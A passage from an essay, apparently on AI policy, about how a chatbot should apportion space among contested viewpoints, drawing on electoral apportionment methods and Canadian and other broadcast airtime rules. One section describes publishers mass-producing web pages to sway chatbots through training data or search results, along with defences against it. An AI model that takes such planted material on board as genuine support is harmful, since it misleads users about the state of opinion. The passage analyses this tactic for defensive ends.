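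None of these weights measures support, so an answer far from all the others gets a large region of the map even if nobody agrees with it. For a proportional answer, it would make more sense to use similarity only to find duplicates, then add up their support and run the apportionment rule. This would undo the six-way split of A. Someone would also have to decide how similar two entries must be before a program merges them, and under D'Hondt an unjustified merger can gain slots.

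Checking whether the same people agree with two statements is a better way to tell if they express similar views than comparing their wording, because "the minimum wage should rise" and "the minimum wage should not rise" differ by one word. The expanding approvals procedure described earlier applies this idea by letting supporters of similar statements pool their budgets.

### Web pages written for chatbots

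If support is measured by counting documents, a manipulator can inflate it by publishing more of them, without tampering with the list or the survey. Some publishers, including networks of pro-Russian news sites, already produce huge numbers of web pages that seem aimed more at AI systems than at human readers. These pages could affect a model through its training data or, more quickly, through the search results it reads before answering.

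Tests of whether this works have produced conflicting results. In some, popular chatbots repeated false claims from such networks in a substantial share of answers. In others, they did so rarely, and mostly on obscure questions about which reputable sources had published little. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. The tests measured how often chatbots repeated particular false claims, so they don't show whether mass publication changes how much space a chatbot gives each side of a debate.

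A system that counted documents would be easier to influence than current chatbots, because every extra page would count by design. Suppose it finds 100,000 documents on a question, divided as in the running example, so E has 3,000. Under Sainte-Laguë, another 2,334 documents would win E a slot, and a language model could write them in an afternoon. If support were instead measured by a survey of a country with 10 million adults, E's supporters would have to win over about 233,000 people to win the slot.

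### Which defences would work?

Random samples of people are the strongest defence against inflated support. A manipulator can't choose who is in the sample, and writing more doesn't give anyone extra weight. Online panels that anyone can join are much weaker, because the same person or program can sign up repeatedly.

Someone could manipulate the allocation by commissioning several surveys and using the one whose result they prefer, even if every survey uses an honest random sample. In the running example, C loses its second slot to A under Sainte-Laguë if C's measured support falls from 16% to 15.6% while A's stays the same. The margin of error in a survey of 1,000 people is more than two percentage points, so chance alone could produce a change that small. Announcing each survey before it starts and publishing every result would prevent this selective reporting.

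Auditing the support figures is most useful when the result is close. Bredereck and colleagues suggest using their algorithms after an election to find how few votes would have changed the outcome, and requesting a recount if the number is small. A developer could publish the same figure with each allocation. In the survey of 1,000 people, three respondents decide A's sixth slot under D'Hondt, so nobody should draw strong conclusions from that slot. Publishing detailed support figures while a survey is open would be a mistake, because the most efficient campaigns need exact counts.

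Publishing the lists of viewpoints addresses splitting and merging, provided that the developer finalizes each list before seeing the support figures. People who think a list divides their position unfairly can then object. The developer can also rerun the allocation with other reasonable lists to check whether the result changes. Volunteers might examine the lists for abortion or immigration, but hardly anyone will check thousands of lists that a model has written for minor questions, where manipulation is easiest.

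For such questions, a lottery for the leftover slots may be a better safeguard than public scrutiny. As described earlier, splitting or merging viewpoints doesn't change the total number of slots they get on average. Inflating a viewpoint's support still helps it, but only in proportion to the number of supporters added. Three extra supporters raise E's average from 0.30 to 0.58 slots instead of winning it a whole slot.

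## Should weight be proportional, equal or something in between?

Even with an honest survey and a fair list of viewpoints, it is still necessary to decide whether a viewpoint's share of an answer should depend on its support at all. Election broadcasting law is the closest precedent because it divides real airtime. Several countries compromise by giving every party some time and large parties more. For a chatbot, a better compromise on contested questions is often to give each viewpoint's best argument at similar length and report its support as a number.

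### Canada's 390 minutes

Under the Government of Canada's *Canada Elections Act* (2000), every licensed broadcaster must offer registered parties six and a half hours of prime time for purchase during a general election campaign. The parties can divide these 390 minutes by unanimous agreement. If they fail to agree within four weeks of meeting, an official called the Broadcasting Arbitrator divides the time, starting from a formula based on the previous general election:

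$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{seats} + \text{votes} + \tfrac12\,\text{candidates}}{2.5}$$

Each term is the party's percentage of the total. Seats and votes therefore count for 40% each and candidates for 20%. No party may get more than half of the total time, and any excess goes to the others in proportion. The arbitrator may depart from the formula if the result would be unfair to a party or against the public interest.

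Arbitrators have used that power a great deal. Peter Grant, who took the post in 1992, generally divided a third of the airtime equally and the rest by the formula. In 2016 the equal part rose to half, and the Broadcasting Arbitrator's *2022 Allocation of Paid Time* (2022) kept it there.

The latest figures come from *Reallocation of Paid Time* (Song, 2025), the order that applied to the April 2025 election, and they fit the same half-and-half split. The equal half gives each of the 16 parties 12.2 minutes. Doubling whatever a party received beyond that gives roughly what it would have received under the formula alone. The table compares the order with three alternatives, in minutes.

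| Party | Votes in 2021 | Proportional to votes | Formula alone | 2025 order | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 33.7% | 131.6 | 123.6 | 74 | 24.4 |
| Liberal | 32.6% | 127.2 | 141.6 | 83 | 24.4 |
| New Democratic | 17.8% | 69.5 | 53.6 | 39 | 24.4 |
| Bloc Québécois | 7.6% | 29.8 | 30.6 | 27.5 | 24.4 |
| People's Party | 4.9% | 19.3 | 19.6 | 22 | 24.4 |
| Green | 2.3% | 9.1 | 14.6 | 19.5 | 24.4 |
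| Ten others together | 0.9% | 3.5 | 6.3 | 125 | 243.8 |

The ten smallest parties got 32% of the time with less than 1% of the votes. The order scores about 16 on the Gallagher index when measured against votes, which is close to the average for British elections in the 1980s. The formula alone would have scored about 4, and an equal split about 31.

The Liberals got nine minutes more than the Conservatives despite winning fewer votes. The formula counts seats, and Canada's electoral system had given the Liberals 160 seats to the Conservatives' 119. A chatbot's division of its answers could be distorted in the same way if its measure of support reflected some other unequal process, such as how often newspapers quote each side.

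Rounding is a minor issue here. The Broadcasting Arbitrator's *2006 Allocation of Paid Time* (2006) rounded each party's result to the nearest half-minute, which allocated 389.5 minutes in total and left half a minute unassigned. Sainte-Laguë would have assigned it by dividing the airtime into 780 half-minute slots, but half a minute hardly matters to a party with 99 minutes.

### Enough time to make a case

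Grant departed from the formula mainly because he thought small parties needed enough time to make a meaningful case to potential supporters, rather than because they had a right to equality. Based on the 2006 election results, the formula alone would have given two parties no time and another two 30 seconds each. He based his estimate of how much time was enough on a 1992 referendum, in which campaign advertisements became particularly effective once a committee had 10 to 20 minutes. Over the years he invited the parties to show that some other amount was adequate, but none did.

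The one-third split gave the smallest parties between 8 and 11 minutes in 2006. The free time that some networks must provide, which follows the same proportions as the paid time, would bring them past ten minutes. One party objected that ten small parties with about 0.5% of the votes between them would get 24% of the time. Grant kept the one-third split as a middle ground.

This reasoning applies fairly well to text. An argument has a minimum length, whoever holds it, and a strictly proportional share can fall below that length. But the minimum justifies a fixed amount for each viewpoint, not a fixed fraction of the whole. When Canada made it easier to register a party, more parties divided the equal third and each got less, although Grant's ten minutes had not changed.

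Song's later orders show how much depends on the length of the list. All of the following allocations use the results of the 2021 election:

| Allocation | Parties on the list | Liberal Party | Smallest registered parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 22 | 77:00 | 9:00 |
| July 2024 | 17 | 81:30 | 11:30 |
| March 2025 | 16 | 83:00 | 12:00 |

The middle row is from Song (2024), *2024 Allocation of Paid Time*. The Liberals gained six minutes in less than three years without winning any more votes, because other parties had left the list.

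The equal part also rewards splitting. If one of the 16 parties in 2025 had registered as two, it would have received two equal parts of about 11.5 minutes instead of one of 12.2, a gain of nearly 11 minutes. Parties that merge lose time for the same reason. The Act slightly increases the loss, because a merged party keeps the combined seats and votes but counts only the larger of the two lists of candidates. This is tolerable in Canada because registering a party takes effort, but whoever lists viewpoints for a chatbot can split one with almost no effort.

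The 50% cap on a party's share would work badly for chatbot answers. If only two viewpoints qualified for space, neither could get more than half, so each would get exactly half, even if one had 97% support and the other 3%.

Another Canadian rule is worth copying. The Broadcasting Arbitrator's *Broadcasting Guidelines* (2025) explain that if a party nominates no candidates, its time lapses and no other party receives it. A chatbot could likewise leave a viewpoint's slot empty when it has no further argument worth making, which would be better than padding it.

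### Floors, tiers and equal time elsewhere

Under Section 5 of Germany's Parties Act, in a copy from TU Dresden, public bodies should treat all parties equally when they provide facilities or other benefits. They may vary the amount by a party's importance, but each party must get at least the minimum it needs for its purpose. A party large enough to form a parliamentary group in the Bundestag must get at least half as much as any other party.

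*Merkblatt Rundfunkveranstalter Wahlwerbung*, a leaflet from the state media regulator Medienanstalt RLP, applies the same floor to election airtime. It measures a party's importance by its membership, age, organisation and representation in the relevant parliament or council, so election results are only one factor. For viewpoints, that would mean counting how many people hold a position, how long people have argued for it and how developed the case is.

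The German floor would considerably change the running example, in which a 200-word answer covers viewpoints with 47%, 27%, 16%, 7% and 3% support. If all except the last qualify for the floor and everything else stays proportional, the 47% viewpoint gets 76 words, the 7% viewpoint gets 38 and the 3% viewpoint gets 5. A few respondents could decide whether a viewpoint gets 38 words or only a few, a weakness that written minimums share.

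The New Zealand Electoral Commission's *Broadcasting allocation for the 2026 general election* gives nine small parties $78,887 each for election broadcasting, or 1.9% of the total of about $4.15 million. Giving these parties equal amounts avoids the need to measure small differences in their support. Equal shares for the smallest viewpoints would also suit a chatbot, because a survey of 1,000 people can't reliably distinguish 0.5% support from 1%.

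Brazil's system is much more proportional. A 2015 reform divided free airtime 90% by seats in the lower house and 10% equally. French presidential candidates get equal speaking time on air during the official campaign, but each first needs 500 signatures from elected officials. Equal time is workable there because this requirement keeps the list of candidates short. A chatbot that gave equal space to every viewpoint would also need an entry requirement, and popularity is a poor one, for the reasons given in the section on thresholds.

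### Deciding and informing

These laws give small parties much more airtime than their votes would earn them, though the same countries don't do this with seats. This is most likely because airtime comes before voters decide. Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, says in its *Guidelines for TV and radio broadcasters and TV service providers* that equitable coverage protects the public's right to be informed, so that people can make an informed choice. Extra airtime for a small party only lets voters hear more before they decide, so it doesn't directly affect which laws pass the way an extra seat can.

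John Stuart Mill held both halves of this view. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he supported the version of proportional representation devised by Thomas Hare, after whom the Hare quota is named. He thought a minority of voters should have a minority of the representatives, and no more. But in *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that on great open questions, such as property against equality, the opinion in the minority at that time and place deserves special encouragement because it represents the side "in danger of obtaining less than its share" of attention.

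Mill's reasons for hearing a minority opinion do not depend on how many people hold it. The opinion may be true, or may contain the part of the truth that the majority has missed. Even if it is wrong, people who never hear it soon hold the correct view as a prejudice, without knowing the grounds for it. Mill also wanted people to hear opposing arguments in their strongest form, from those who believe them.

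Mill assumed that readers meet the majority's arguments everywhere else, so that a little extra attention for the minority corrects an existing imbalance. He did not propose weights in inverse proportion to support, which would give the 3% viewpoint in the running example 56% of the answer and the 47% viewpoint less than 4%. He also made an exception for mathematics, where all the argument is on one side. Some chatbot users have already met the majority's arguments elsewhere, but others are reading about the question for the first time, and an answer tilted towards the minority would mislead them about both the arguments and the state of opinion.

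The case for equal space is simpler. A reader comparing arguments needs to see each one in full, and an argument's popularity doesn't affect whether it is sound. Judges, for example, don't give the more popular litigant longer to speak. Developers' tests of even-handedness rest on a similar idea. However, equal space can create false balance on factual questions. It also depends on how the viewpoints are listed, because a side that is split into three entries gets three times as much space as an undivided side.

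Small parties favour equal time. Canada's Marxist-Leninist party, CPC(M-L) (2020), says that the country's election agency had recommended equal free time for two decades. It also cites a royal commission's survey in which more than 53% of Canadians wanted to hear more about small parties. The party would benefit from equal time, which would nearly double its 13 minutes. Still, the survey suggests that far more people can want to hear about a viewpoint than support it.

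Proportional space shows how many people hold each view. Someone who asks what the public thinks about conscription wants to know whether most people favour it, and equal paragraphs would hide this. Nobody gains space by splitting or merging viewpoints either, because the parts' shares always add up to the share of the whole.

But the space an answer gives a view is an imprecise measure of its support. In a ten-point list, a view with 47% support gets four or five points. Schmid and colleagues' work on lopsided vaccination panels also suggests that readers may not draw the intended conclusion even from a clear majority.

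Deciding and informing overlap somewhat. A voting-advice answer that names one party comes close to deciding for the user, and an AI agent that acts on a disputed question does decide. Millions of answers can also shift opinion before a vote. But when someone wants to understand a dispute, the number of people who support each view is one useful fact among several, and it doesn't need to determine how much space each view gets.

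### Square roots and other compromises

Between proportional and equal weights lies a family of rules that raise support to a power. Viewpoint $i$, with support $v_i$, gets the share

$$\frac{v_i^{\,a}}{\sum_j v_j^{\,a}}$$

Weights are proportional when the exponent $a$ is 1 and equal when it is 0. The square-root rule uses $a=\tfrac12$. Rules between 0 and 1 are degressive, meaning that a larger viewpoint gets more space than a smaller one, but not proportionally more. The European Parliament divides its seats among countries degressively. Inverse weights correspond to $a=-1$. Ordinary feedback training is at the other extreme, because in the formula from the opening section it typically raises raters' preferences to the 10th power or higher.

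The table shows the running example as a 200-word answer and as a ten-slot list, with slots assigned by Sainte-Laguë. The last column shows how long an answer must be for the 3% viewpoint to get 30 words, about enough for a claim and one reason.

| Rule | Words for 47, 27, 16, 7 and 3% | Ten slots | Length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 94, 54, 32, 14, 6 | 4–3–2–1–0 | 1,000 words |
| One third equal | 76, 49, 35, 23, 17 | 4–2–2–1–1 | 346 words |
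| Half equal | 67, 47, 36, 27, 23 | 4–2–2–1–1 | 261 words |
| Square root | 67, 51, 39, 26, 17 | 3–3–2–1–1 | 354 words |
| Equal | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 2–2–2–2–2 | 150 words |

The three compromises give similar results. Canada's two versions produce the same ten slots, so the choice between a third and a half, which matters to a party buying advertisements, would make no difference in a bulleted list. All three compromises include the smallest viewpoint and show the order of popularity, except that the square root gives the two largest viewpoints the same number of slots.

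The best-known argument for weighting by the square root comes from Lionel Penrose, who in 1946 studied assemblies where each country casts a single block vote. A citizen's chance of deciding a close vote at home is inversely proportional to the square root of the country's population, so giving each country's delegate influence in proportion to that square root equalizes the citizens' influence. The argument depends on block votes and on someone casting the decisive vote. A chatbot's answer involves neither, so here the square root is just one convenient setting between proportional and equal weight.

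Degressive rules also work poorly when there are many viewpoints. Suppose one viewpoint has 50% support and fifty others have 1% each. The square-root rule gives the largest viewpoint 12% of the answer, a half-equal rule gives it 26%, and an equal split gives it 2%. The fifty small viewpoints hardly benefit, because the square-root rule leaves each with three or four words in a 200-word answer.

The same weakness makes manipulation easier. Splitting a viewpoint into $k$ equal parts multiplies its total weight by $k^{1-a}$. Under the square-root rule, listing the 47% viewpoint as six factions raises its share of the text from 34% to 55%. Under the half-equal rule, its share rises from 33.5% to 53.5%. Splitting has no effect only when $a=1$, which is proportional weighting, so a developer who wants a degressive rule needs much stronger control over the list than one who chooses proportional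 airtime.

### Separating the argument from the count

All these rules use the text given to each viewpoint both to present its arguments and, through its length, to show how many people accept them. A chatbot can instead give each viewpoint's best case at similar length and state its support as a number. For the inequality question, the answer might give 40 words each to a higher minimum wage, job training, a basic income and lower taxes on the wealthy, and then report that 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of people chose them. The reader sees a complete argument for each proposal and learns the exact figures, which dividing up ten bullet points could not convey.

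Broadcasters can't easily show a party's level of support alongside its arguments, because the party controls its own airtime and doesn't want to announce that it won 2% of the vote. A chatbot writes the whole answer, so it can put any figure next to any argument.

"Similar length" should allow for different word counts, because one position may rest on a single plain objection and another on a chain of economic reasoning. If both must fill 40 words, the first gets padded or the second loses a step. A more sensible rule would set a minimum that lets each case make sense and a maximum that stops any of them from dominating. If the model gave more space to better arguments, its own judgement of quality would decide the balance on moral questions, and readers would have difficulty checking that judgement.

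The format works less well in short answers. A 200-word answer covering five viewpoints has room for 35 words of argument on each and 25 words of figures, since a viewpoint's name and percentage take about five words. At 100 words, the figures still fit, but each argument shrinks to about 15 words, which is only enough for a slogan. A short answer could therefore report support for all five viewpoints and give arguments for only two or three, chosen in Sainte-Laguë order, with an exception for a small group that the decision affects. The format also becomes too long when there are many viewpoints. Sixteen, as in the Canadian allocation, would take about 560 words at 30 words per argument plus the figures. Few people would read that, so the chatbot would have to group related positions, and whoever does the grouping would gain the power over lists described in the previous section.

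The main evidence against the format comes from Koehler's experiments, which used nearly the same one, pairing exact figures with one comment from each side. The comments distorted people's impressions mainly when experts nearly agreed. So the format looks suitable for contested moral and political questions but risky for factual questions with a clear answer, where a rejected claim needs a rebuttal rather than similar space.

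Many questions also have no survey data. The separated format works better than a proportional one in these cases, because the chatbot can still present the arguments and say that it has no reliable figure for support. A proportional rule needs support figures, so a developer without them would be tempted to let the model guess.

In most cases, the user's question should probably determine the weighting. Someone who asks "What do people in my country think about conscription?" is asking for numbers, so proportional space or a plain table would do. Someone who asks "Should we have conscription?" is asking for arguments, which fit the separated format better. Someone who asks only for the case against conscription should get that case.

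### Who should choose the rule?

In Canada, parliament wrote the formula, the parties may replace it by unanimous agreement, and the arbitrator decides if they can't agree. The parties usually want whatever favours them. In 2006 Grant asked them which approaches they could accept and let them name several. Three parties accepted the formula alone, six accepted the one-third split, nine accepted the half-equal split and ten accepted equal time. In 2022, several parties without seats again asked for equal time, while the largest parties defended the half-equal split.

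A majority vote among parties would almost certainly favour equal time, because in 2025 it would have given 12 of the 16 parties more minutes than they received. If each viewpoint's supporters shared one vote on a chatbot's rule, the result would likewise favour equal space. Giving each person a vote would probably favour something closer to proportional space.

The parties find it easier to agree on an arbitrator. *Monica Song to get third term as broadcasting administrator* (So, 2025) reports that the parties in the House of Commons unanimously supported Song's reappointment. The arbitrator can be dismissed only for cause, and publishes reasons for departing from the formula. But parties without seats have no vote on who gets the job, even though the arbitrator's discretion matters most to them.

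Chatbot developers currently set the rule by default, and they are the obvious candidates to do so. They can adjust the format to the question and correct mistakes quickly. But they may have a commercial or political interest in some answers, and nobody outside can overrule them. An independent arbitrator like Canada's would help with disputes over prominent questions, but could not rule on every question users ask.

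Users could choose between equal, proportional and majority-only answers, which would accommodate people who want different things from an answer. Most would probably never change the setting, so the default would still matter most. Some would pick whichever rule gave their own side the most space, although they would at least know they had done so.

A regulator has more democratic authority than a company, but a rule that fixes how much space each opinion gets would let a government influence how chatbots discuss that government. Canada's allocation rule applies to time for the parties' own political broadcasts, which cover far less than the questions people ask chatbots. It also doesn't require online services to offer parties any time. The safest approach is probably for the developer to set and publish a default that users can change, and for the law to require disclosure without prescribing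 the weights.

### What outsiders would need to see

Anyone with the Canadian order and the last election results can check the arbitrator's arithmetic, as the reconstruction in the 2025 table shows. A chatbot's answer would need to come with comparable information:

- the full list of viewpoints, including any that the answer left out
- the support figure for each one, with its source, date and reference population
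- the rule, including any equal part, power, minimum or cap
- any departure from the rule, with the reason

Canadian election law also offers a model for reporting the support figures. Whoever first publishes an election survey must name its sponsor and the organisation that ran it, and give the dates, the population, the number of people contacted and any margin of error. A longer report must explain how the results were weighted and how people with no opinion were handled. If a survey didn't use recognised statistical methods, the first person to publish it during the campaign must say so. The same disclosure would suit figures from simulated respondents, because they look just like survey results once they appear in an answer.

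A short note under the answer could cover the essentials and link to the remaining details: "Support figures come from a June survey of 1,000 adults. Each view gets similar space. Two views below 1% are not shown."

Disclosing the rule doesn't prove that the model follows it, as the biased-coin test in the opening section showed. Outside researchers would also need permission to ask the same question many times and count the words each viewpoint receives. For a lottery, they would need many more answers, or a record of the draws, because they can't tell from a single list whether a viewpoint really had a 30% chance of appearing.
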